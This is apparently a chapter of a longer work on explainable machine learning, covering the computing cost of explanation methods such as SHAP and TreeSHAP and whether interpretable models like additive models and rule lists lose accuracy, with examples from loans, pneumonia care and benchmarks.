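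TreeSHAP does this by going down each tree once and recording what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each branch. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives its running time as O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. The O notation describes how the time grows, not the exact number of steps. The direct method takes O(TLM2ᴹ), where M is the number of features. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 features, the first expression is about 2.3 million and the second about 2 million billion.

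In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied TreeSHAP to a model of chronic kidney disease with 333 features. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable attributions for the dataset, and over three years to produce interaction values, which also show the joint effect of each pair of features. In the loan model, one such pair is income and payment record. TreeSHAP makes these more complete explanations practical to compute.

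TreeSHAP works only for trees. Its results are exact in that they contain no sampling error, but Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that it does not correctly solve the problem its developers set. The developers wanted to fill in absent features according to what usually accompanies the known ones, which probably can't be done quickly even for trees. TreeSHAP's default method instead estimates the effect of absent features from the branches of the tree, and so solves a slightly different problem.

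### Learned explainers

FastSHAP trains a second neural network to produce the attributions. During training, the network outputs shares for an applicant, and the program picks a random subset of features and compares the sum of their shares with the amount by which those features alone change the output. For the applicant with all three advantages, the correct shares for income and a clean record are 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 by which the two features together raise the score. Income alone raises it by only 0.20, so that subset gives an error of 0.10. No set of shares fits every subset, but the Shapley values have the smallest weighted average squared error, so the network can be trained to produce them without any examples of correct shares.

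FastSHAP does most of its computation during training, before it explains any photographs. Jethani and colleagues trained it for 694 minutes, and it then explained 1,000 small photographs in 0.04 minutes, compared with 454 minutes for KernelSHAP. At those rates, FastSHAP would take less total time than KernelSHAP after about 1,530 photographs. GradCAM, a much simpler method, took 0.38 minutes without such training, and FastSHAP would need to explain about two million photographs to match its total time.

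*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports similar figures for another learned explainer of image classifiers, which took 4.5 hours to train on four graphics processors. Including training, its total computing time matched that of the slowest of three other methods after about 1,200 explanations and that of the fastest after about 19,000.

Like any trained model, a learned explainer can be wrong about an unusual applicant. The bank would also need to retrain it after changing the loan model. For photographs, Jethani and colleagues did not require FastSHAP's shares to add up to the output.

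### Recent measurements

*Learning to Explain* (2026) timed explanation methods for text classifiers on the same hardware. LIME took an average of 8.3 seconds per explanation, Integrated Gradients 5.1 seconds and SHAP 0.9 seconds, while a learned explainer produced almost 14 explanations per second. Reading off the model's attention weights was even faster but much less accurate.

Whether a learned method saves time over SHAP depends on the model being explained. In *ExplainerPFN* (2026), SHAP took 95 seconds to calculate 1,000 feature shares for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but 1.6 seconds for a small neural network. A learned method took between two and three seconds for either model.

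Some models produce an explanation as part of the prediction, with almost no extra computation. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) proposes one such forecasting model. Among methods that explain a forecast afterwards, one that hides parts of the input took as much computation as 46 ordinary predictions, and Integrated Gradients took as much as 91. The built-in explanations also scored higher for faithfulness. But two older forecasting models whose explanations needed little extra computation had negative faithfulness scores, so building an explanation into a model does not ensure that it is faithful.

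Language models are a harder case because each run takes a lot of computation. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, note that by default SHAP makes 500 extra calls to the model for one explanation, and LIME makes 5,000. If each call used as much energy as Bahi's short chatbot answer, one explanation would use 170 watt-hours with SHAP and 1,700 with LIME. A call that returned only "lend" or "refuse" would use less energy, but the explanation would still use hundreds or thousands of times as much as the decision.

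They also timed explanations for a language model that predicted the outcomes of Indian court appeals. On a computer without a graphics processor, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds (22 minutes) per case. Their own method, Rule of Thumb, took 1,160 seconds for the first case and less than a tenth of a millisecond for each one after that. Rule of Thumb fits a single simple model to predictions the language model has already made, so it doesn't need to call the language model again.

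Rule of Thumb's explanations matched the passages people had marked as important slightly better than SHAP's did, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The method also measures something different, namely how much knowing a feature helps someone predict the output. It can therefore credit a feature that the loan model never uses, such as phone ownership in the earlier example. Rawal and colleagues see being able to include such features as an advantage. It could help a regulator look for discrimination, but it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what to change.

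Few studies directly measure how much energy explanation methods use. *The Cost of Understanding* (2023) compared SHAP with a procedure that repeatedly removes features and reruns the model. For a tree-based cancer classifier, SHAP tended to use less energy, with many runs below 25 watt-hours compared with about 30 for the other procedure. For an image detector that needed KernelSHAP, SHAP used significantly more. The study shows how much the choice of algorithm affects energy use, but does not isolate the energy that an explanation adds to a model.

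### Which models a computer can explain quickly

Faster hardware helps little if the work doubles with every added feature. Computer scientists therefore ask whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They believe, but have not proved, that NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

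Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this test to models with yes-or-no features and decisions. They compared linear rules, neural networks and binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees.

| Question about a decision | Linear rule | Binary decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
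| Are some *k* features enough to guarantee it? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Believed to be harder than NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many possible cases get a "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

The loan example shows why the first question is easy for a linear rule. The bank's decisions, though not its scores, follow a points system: two points for a high income, one for low debt, one for no missed payments, and a loan for anyone with three or more. The refused applicant has two points and needs one more. In a larger points system, a computer could rank the possible changes by the points they add and make the biggest ones first. A neural network has no such ranking, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others. With thirty features, a program that tried every combination might have to check 142,506 groups of five.

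Neural networks were at least as hard to explain as the other models on every question, and Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Linear rules were easier to explain than decision diagrams on one question and harder on another, so the better choice depends on which explanation the bank has to give.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also studied how hard it is to compute exact SHAP values. If the features are independent, the computation takes polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, but it is #P-hard (at least as hard as the #P-complete problems) for logistic regression and common neural networks. If the features are related, as income and debt usually are, the computation can be hard even for a model that just returns the value of one feature.

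The result for logistic regression is surprising, because Theologes recommended that model for being easy to explain. The difficulty comes from the last step, which converts the weighted total into a probability. An analyst can avoid this difficulty by explaining the total or reading the coefficients. These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they do not rule out getting good estimates by sampling.

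A computer can also easily explain a model that no person could read. One example is the 300-feature version of the loan formula, which has 44,850 pair terms. With absent features set to 0, computing its exact Shapley values only requires splitting each pair term equally between its two features, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

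### The reader's time

People also differ from computers in what slows them down. In two related studies, people answered timed questions about explanations written as rules. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations and more new concepts made people slower and less satisfied, but had much less effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that new concepts slowed people most, followed by length. Repeating the same feature in several rules made little difference, although researchers had worked to avoid it.

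For example, a bank might define a "reliable earner" as someone with a high income and no missed payments, and then use that term in its rules. Participants in both studies were faster when the conditions were written out within the rule than when they were defined separately, though most writers would expect the definition to help. The exercises were short and had no time limit, and the 2019 study suggests that with one, the separate definitions would have caused mistakes instead of delays.

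Shortening an explanation can save a lot of reading time. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) estimates that a robot's account of its actions would take three minutes to read at one level of detail and seven at another, and that shortened versions would take 25 and 32 seconds. These estimates assume typical reading speeds. Nobody timed readers or tested whether they understood the short versions as well as the long ones.

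Explanations don't necessarily make a task take longer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people took an average of 3.55 minutes per task with explanations and 3.68 without, a difference that was not significant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant effect on time when a language model explained its answers. But people who saw an explanation were less likely to get the question right when the model's answer was wrong.

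### When efficiency helps and when it conflicts

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications and refuses 30,000. Scoring them all at one millisecond each takes 100 seconds. Explaining the refusals by sampling, with 2,000 model runs per refusal, takes about 17 hours of computing. If each refused applicant spends 30 seconds reading the letter, that adds up to 250 hours. A faster explanation method would save the bank some electricity, but a clearer letter would probably do more good. If the model were as slow to explain as the one for court cases, the computing would take 11,000 hours, and the explanation method would become the main problem.

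Efficiency supports explainability when it comes from using a simpler model. Cutting the number of features from thirty to twenty would reduce the time needed to compute exact Shapley values from 12.4 days to about 17 minutes. The model would also take less computation to run, and a letter explaining its decision would have fewer features to cover.

The two conflict when the bank needs a large model, or when it wants a fuller explanation of any model. The kidney disease model had 55,278 pairs of features. Even if TreeSHAP could calculate an interaction value for every pair, no patient would read them all, so someone would have to choose which to show.

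Explainability and efficiency can also conflict over latency. If the bank has to answer within 50 milliseconds, it can't spend two seconds on an explanation first. It could send each decision immediately and prepare explanations overnight, for refused applicants only. But a loan officer who needs the reasons before making a decision can't wait until morning, so the bank would need a model it can explain in seconds.

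## Whether interpretable models predict less accurately

Interpretable models usually need little computing power and are quick to explain, so a bank has little reason to use a black box unless it predicts better, as many people assume it will. On tabular data, such as credit, health and court records, good interpretable models are often within a percentage point or two of the accuracy of boosted trees and other established black boxes, though newer neural networks may have widened the gap. Images and text are a separate problem, because a single pixel or letter means little on its own.

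### DARPA's chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off between prediction accuracy and explainability comes from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which in 2016 invited proposals for making AI explainable. The chart, in DARPA's slides for that programme, shows neural networks as more accurate but harder to explain than decision trees.

The chart was not based on data. The slides mark explainability as "notional", and Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the whole graph "notional". They say only that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability, and that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. The programme aimed to escape this trade-off, and a second version of the chart shows where its new techniques were meant to fall.

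Rudin objects that the chart looks like the result of an experiment in which someone ran every method on one dataset. The axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms such an experiment would use. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair. Rudin adds that anyone can produce an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. For example, if the bank deleted the last term of its loan formula and changed nothing else, applicants with a high income and a clean record would score 0.20 too low. In a fair test, the bank would first adjust the remaining numbers.

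### Additive models

The strongest interpretable rivals to black boxes on tabular data are often generalised additive models. Such a model has the form:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a number of points. To give a probability, the model converts the total as logistic regression does. In a linear model every curve is a straight line, but an additive model can learn other shapes. For example, the curve for savings might rise steeply up to €10,000 and then level off. Because no other feature changes the points for savings, one graph shows their entire effect on the total.

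An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves from small decision trees. In ordinary boosting, each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees, and one tree can test several features, which mixes their effects. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree for a curve uses a single feature. The program takes the features in turn, makes a very small correction each time, and repeats the cycle many times. Training may produce thousands of trees, but the program adds up all the trees for each feature to get one curve, so the reader needs only one graph per feature.

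Some effects depend on two features at once, so the program can add terms for pairs:

F(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

It adds a limited number of pairs of features, choosing those that explain most of the remaining error. A reader can view each pair as a grid, with one feature along each side and colours showing the points. The bank's loan formula already has this form, with three separate effects and one pair (income and payment record).

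Suppose the bank wanted to do without the pair. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest formula without it is:

chance of repayment = 0.25 + 0.30*I* + 0.10*D* + 0.20*M*

Every score is now wrong by 0.05, but all eight decisions stay the same. The simpler model is therefore less accurate if the bank needs the probability, perhaps to set an interest rate, but not if it needs only the decision.

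Additive models do worse when many features act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but weaker where these high-order interactions dominate. In an extreme case, a payment might be fraudulent if it shows exactly one or all three of three warning signs, and legitimate otherwise. If the signs are independent and each is present half the time, knowing one or two of them doesn't help predict fraud. An additive model with pairwise interactions would do no better than guessing, while a decision tree that tested all three signs would always be right.

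Additive models can also be hard to read. A model with 300 features has 300 graphs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey with the same title as the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, notes that even fairly simple additive models are difficult to interpret when a problem has more than two possible outcomes.

The difference in accuracy between two interpretable models can be larger than the difference between an interpretable model and a black box. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which proposes a neural network with an additive structure, compares models on the "treasury" dataset of 1,049 records. The linear model's error was 0.90, compared with 0.22 for GAMI-Net, 0.21 for another additive model and 0.25 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Someone who had tried only the linear model as an interpretable option would have concluded that interpretability greatly reduced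 accuracy. GAMI-Net's developers made the comparison, but the other additive model had the lowest error on this dataset.

### The pneumonia model

The standard argument for additive models comes from a medical case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

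The researchers nevertheless decided against using the neural network on patients, because another program had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have put them in danger. The neural network had probably learned the pattern too, and nobody could check what else it had learned.

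Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with additive models that included pairs of features. The records covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and about 11% had died. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.86, while random forests and boosted trees had 0.85 and logistic regression had 0.84. Logistic regression did much better than it had in the 1990s, so part of the original gap may have come from how the researchers set up the earlier comparison. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees both reached 0.78.

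The new model also contained the asthma rule, but this time doctors could see it and remove it without changing anything else. Removing it would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the hospital records, because people with asthma did die less often in those records. It would also make the model safer, because the records describe patients who received intensive care, and the model would have been used to decide who received it.

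*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared different ways of training additive models on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records, and found that these methods could lead to different insights. A doctor can rely on a model's graph as a description of the model, but not necessarily of patients, because another training method might have produced a different graph.

### Rudin's claim that the gap is usually small

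Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is about structured data with meaningful features. Once such data has been carefully prepared, Rudin says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and short lists of rules.

Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included written repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, then reprocessing the data. Their most accurate predictors were simple models with few features. In projects like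 this one, interpretability can improve accuracy in a way that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure.

Another example is CORELS, an algorithm that finds short lists of rules. It searches for the list that minimises:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If the user sets λ to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For court records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict that someone will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. For everyone else, the model predicts no new arrest in that period.

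According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as the courts' COMPAS tool, which takes more than 130 factors. Having so many factors makes mistakes more likely. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Matching COMPAS, however, does not show that three rules can match the best complex model. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it were not secret. Rudin's stronger evidence is a set of studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well for many types of crime.

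*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may be enough for some purposes, but a lender could lose a lot of money by giving up the rest.

Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen (2023) have a low opinion of separate explanations for black boxes, which *Algorithmic Explainability* calls "fool's gold". But they think interpretable models involve real trade-offs, and that choosing one, in medicine and elsewhere, may sometimes mean accepting lower accuracy. They think people should face that choice openly. Their view is compatible with the accuracy gap usually being small, because a hospital has to decide about a particular model, and the gap for that model may be larger than usual.

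### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

Rudin and colleagues also have a theory of why simple models do so well. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that performs nearly as well as the best one:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the best model in F, and θ is how much extra error the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

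In the loan example, a decision rule assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each of the eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the bank's present decisions are the best ones, the eight kinds are equally common, and the bank will tolerate a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy. If everyone behaves as predicted, a rule that is wrong about even one kind of applicant loses at least 12.5 points, so only the best rule is in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is therefore 1/256, or 0.4%.

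Now suppose that 30% of applicants of every kind do the opposite of what the bank expects, because some lose their jobs and others receive unexpected help. The best rule is right 70% of the time. A rule that is wrong about one kind of applicant is still right about 30% of those applicants, so it loses 0.125 × (0.70 − 0.30), or five percentage points of accuracy. The bank can now accept any rule that is wrong about no more than two kinds. There are 37 such rules, including "lend to people with high incomes", and the ratio rises to 14.5%.

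Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, that noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. A complex model tends to fit chance patterns in noisy training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test it, and they switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is nearly as accurate as the best one. They report that this fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, is often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education, where human behaviour and luck make outcomes hard to predict.

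A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that, under certain assumptions, simpler models do exist in the set. A bank could use this result to judge whether a simple model is worth looking for before it pays for the search. The search can still be difficult, and the assumptions may not hold for the bank's data.

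Noise also harms applicants. Semenova and colleagues found that as noise increases, the models in the Rashomon set tend to disagree more about individual cases, so more refusals depend on which of these models the bank happens to use.

### The price of explainability in clustering

Mathematicians have calculated how much worse clustering can become, in the worst case, when its results must be explainable. Clustering means sorting cases into groups without any record of the right answer. For example, a bank might sort its customers into *k* groups so that those in each group are as alike as possible. The *k*-medians version minimizes the total distance between customers and the centres of their groups, where each distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. The *k*-means version minimizes the sum of the squared straight-line distances.

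The best groups may have boundaries that depend on all the features at once. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) calls a clustering explainable if it comes from a decision tree with one leaf per group, where each question compares a single feature with a threshold. The price of explainability is the largest value, over all possible datasets, of the ratio:

cost of the best clustering from such a tree / cost of the best clustering of any kind

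Suppose a bank records whether customers have missed each of ten kinds of bill. Many customers have missed none, many have missed all ten, and ten customers have each missed one, a different bill in each case. The best division into two groups places those ten with the customers who missed none, at a distance of 1 each, for a total distance of 10. A tree with two leaves can divide customers using only one question, such as "Did this customer miss an electricity bill?" That places the customer who missed only an electricity bill with those who missed everything, at a distance of 9. The other nine are still at a distance of 1 each, so the total is 18, which is 1.8 times the total for the best division.

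With more kinds of bill the ratio approaches 2, and it can never be higher for two groups. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved this as part of a general result for *k*-medians and also narrowed the range for *k*-means:

| Problem | The price is at least | The price is at most |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-medians | About ln *k*, for large *k* | 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)) |
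| *k*-means | Proportional to *k* | Proportional to *k* ln ln *k* |

For ten groups, the penalty for interpretability is at most about 3.8 with *k*-medians. The penalty grows much faster with *k*-means, because squaring the distances makes a few badly placed customers add a lot to the total. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) gives the same upper bound for *k*-means, so the small gap between the upper and lower bounds seems to have still been open in March 2026.

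The loss is much smaller on ordinary data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments in which the ratio was close to 1 for several real datasets, and derives bounds far below the worst case for favourable data. Allowing more complicated trees can also avoid the loss. *SpEx* (2025) cites a method that can reproduce any *k*-means clustering exactly, but notes that the result is arguably less explainable.

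These theorems show that a strict definition of explainability can make results much worse on some datasets and barely worse on others, so good results on ten datasets do not guarantee a good result on an eleventh. The theorems do not apply directly to loan decisions, where there is a right answer to predict.

### What the benchmarks found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, for a total of 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability, which is a weaker claim than equal accuracy on every dataset. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also developed one of the leading additive models, but the extensive search over settings gave the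 black-box models a fair chance.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* considers the evidence from Kruschel and colleagues strong but criticises their narrow selection of datasets. It tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. When the task was to choose between two classes, as in lending, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best on it. The study leaves out black-box models, so it can help a bank choose among interpretable models but does not measure how much accuracy, if any, the bank would lose by using one.

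Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared the two kinds of model directly on two public-policy problems. The models had to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 Portuguese student records, and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to go first. Since schools and assessors can deal with only some cases, the researchers also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases that the model ranked highest.

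| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best black box was only about 0.01 more accurate than the best interpretable model on each problem. Their precision was equal for the students, but XGBoost's was seven percentage points higher for the houses. If assessors used XGBoost to choose a quarter of the houses to visit, about 5,400, they would find roughly 380 more above the threshold than if they used the interpretable model. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference. The student figures overstate the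 performance of every model, because the data on absences and failed classes included the year that the models were supposed to predict.

For a benchmark in *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do (2025) compared neural networks with nearly equal predictive performance. They trained three networks on data about credit, income and diabetes until the networks had similar F1 scores, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. They then scored each network's SHAP explanations on eight measures, including faithfulness, stability and brevity.

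On the credit data, F1 scores ranged from 0.768 to 0.772 and explainability scores from 0.50 to 0.56. On the income data, explainability ranged more widely, from 0.46 to 0.57. Models that predict equally well can have explanations of different quality. Nguyen and Do say the most complex network, a transformer, has strong explainability, but its lead was small on two datasets and it scored well below one of the simpler networks on income. The networks differed much more in efficiency. On the credit data, the simplest network scored 0.99 for sustainability, which covers computation and emissions, and the transformer scored 0.25. All three networks are black boxes, so the benchmark does not test whether an interpretable model could have matched them.

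### Tabular foundation models

Most of the evidence for a small gap in accuracy comes from comparisons with boosted trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks. Developers have since introduced tabular foundation models, which work differently. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network trained in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. A bank would give it a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applications, and it would predict the new outcomes in one pass, without first training on the bank's data.

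*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabICLv2, had the best average results, although the researchers had not adjusted them for the task. The two models' advantage was largest when there were few records or few defaults.

The size of the improvement varies with the data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared a TabPFN model with XGBoost on 49 datasets. The TabPFN model scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). An interpretable model that equalled XGBoost on those datasets would therefore score about 0.01 to 0.05 lower than the TabPFN model on average.

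Rankings can make a lead in accuracy look bigger than it is. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' report on their own model, uses *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets. According to the report, a version of the model that does extra computation for each prediction beats every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. Elo ratings don't measure how large each win is, so a model that was slightly better on most datasets could have the same rating as one that was much better.

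AIMultiple, an industry research site, compared logistic regression, an interpretable model, with newer foundation models. On small datasets with only numbers, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.912, while the best foundation model had 0.937. When the data also included categories, such as type of job, logistic regression's AUC fell to 0.775. A more flexible interpretable model might have done better, since logistic regression cannot learn curved relationships or interactions between pairs of variables unless someone adds terms for them.

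Rudin's claim is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, at least for organisations that want the most accurate model available. The typical gap is probably still a few points, but a few points can be valuable to a lender. A foundation model is also harder to explain than a boosted tree, because its answer depends on both a large network and all the past loans in the table. The bank could still use one to find out how accurate a model can be and then see how close an additive model comes, which is a use of black boxes that Rudin accepts.

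### Who builds the features

Rudin's claim applies to data with meaningful features, which somebody has to create. In the loan formula, "no missed payments" may summarise years of dates and amounts. An analyst had to decide how late a payment could be before it counted as missed. If a black box received the raw dates and the simple formula received the analyst's summary, equal accuracy would be partly due to the analyst's work.

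Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take a lot of effort to build, and that many organisations have no staff trained to build them, but thinks that for serious decisions the effort is worth making to avoid a flawed model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Models that differ little in accuracy may therefore differ more in the effort and training time they need. On the other hand, benchmarks with fixed data can understate how accurate interpretable models could be, because analysts can't improve the features after reading a model, as the New York team did.

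The choice of datasets also affects the comparison. To compare its methods fairly, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* left out artificial datasets and those with too many missing values, and included only classification problems with two classes. Real credit records often have missing values, but a method that handles them well has no advantage in such a test.

### Whether people understand the interpretable models

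A comparison of accuracy matters less if people cannot understand the supposedly interpretable model. Bell and colleagues tested whether people could understand such models, using 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model. Everyone got a general description and a list of the features that mattered most overall. They also saw the formula if the interpretable model was linear, or the diagram if it was a decision tree. The black box was a random forest, and some people also got SHAP explanations for it.

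The participants had to predict the model's answer for one student or house, and to name the feature that was most important to the model overall. Their performance did not differ significantly between black boxes and interpretable models on either task. They did worst at naming the most important feature with the decision tree, because they often chose the feature at the top of the diagram. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. In education, the participants who best predicted the answers had seen the black box without SHAP, which gave them the least to read.

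These results seriously challenge the assumption that a formula or diagram can be understood without further explanation, but the tasks were easy to do without understanding the model. For example, a teacher who expects a student with many failed classes to fail again may correctly guess the output of any reasonable model. The second task also confused some participants, who named the most important feature for the particular student or house they were shown. Finally, the study does not show that people understood the most accurate model, XGBoost, equally well, because it tested a different black box.

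It also did not include additive models, on which much of the case for a small gap depends. Kruschel and colleagues judged how readable these models were by examining the graphs on their own, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used substitutes for readability, such as the number of terms or the size of a tree. A bank that chose an additive model for its accuracy would still have to find out whether its loan officers could read the curves.

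## Whether neural networks lose performance when made explainable

An additive model needs features that mean something on their own, so it is of little use for images and text, where neural networks do best. Developers who want an explainable network can restrict its design, train it with most of its connections missing, analyze its parts after training, or read the reasoning it writes. Each approach has a drawback, though not always a loss of accuracy. Some need far more computation, and others leave the network unchanged and explain only part of what it does.

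### FICO's interpretable latent features

Each neuron, or hidden node, in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. In an ordinary network with 30 input features, every neuron in the first layer combines all 30, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron represents.

FICO tries to avoid this with the latent features that Zoldi recommended in 2019. FICO's *Deep Dive* describes training a network to minimise:

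mean squared error + λ × sum of absolute weights

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.01, a connection with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the total, so training tends to remove the connection unless it reduces the error by more than that. FICO's example treats a neuron with one or two remaining inputs as resolved. For a neuron with more, the program trains a new network to reproduce that neuron's output from its inputs, under the same penalty. It repeats this until no neuron has more than two inputs.

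The measure of explanation quality is therefore the number of inputs per neuron. In their patent for the method, *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, Zoldi and Rahman (2021) say that the limit is often two because most people cannot effectively visualise more than two dimensions. An analyst could draw a grid showing how a neuron combines income and payment record, as with a pair of features in an additive model. But the limit applies to each neuron, not to the whole network. Thirty features make 435 possible pairs, and some neurons feed into others, so a network could be decomposable in Lipton's sense and still be too big to work through.

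There is little evidence on accuracy. The patent asserts that the method simplifies the features without sacrificing predictive power. It also suggests training separate simplified networks for different groups of people to retain that power, which implies that a single network may lose some. FICO's *Fighting Bias* tested the method on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. It describes the simplified network's performance as very similar to the original's, but the text gives no figure.

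In the same test, the simplified network had the advantage of dropping race and gender, which the original network had used. But when FICO skewed the data more heavily, some latent features took different values for different groups, so the bias had come back through other inputs. An analyst could at least see which pair of inputs was responsible and retrain the network without it.

### Concept bottlenecks

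A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020:

input → concepts → answer

Suppose a bank's network processes ten years of an applicant's transactions. It could predict whether the applicant has a high income, low debt and no missed payments, and then apply the loan formula. If the network had misclassified a late transfer between the applicant's own accounts as a missed payment, a loan officer could correct that prediction, and the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.80.

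Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer, so someone has to label each past case with the correct concepts as well as the correct answer. Developers can judge the explanation by how accurately the network predicts the concepts.

The bottleneck loses any useful information that the concepts leave out. If a recent change of job affects repayment and none of the three concepts covers it, the network cannot use that information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid designs that reduce the resulting loss of performance by adding a second channel for information outside the named concepts. This makes the explanation less complete, because nobody has named what the second channel carries. The channel could also carry information about the named concepts, so some designs add a training step that removes it.

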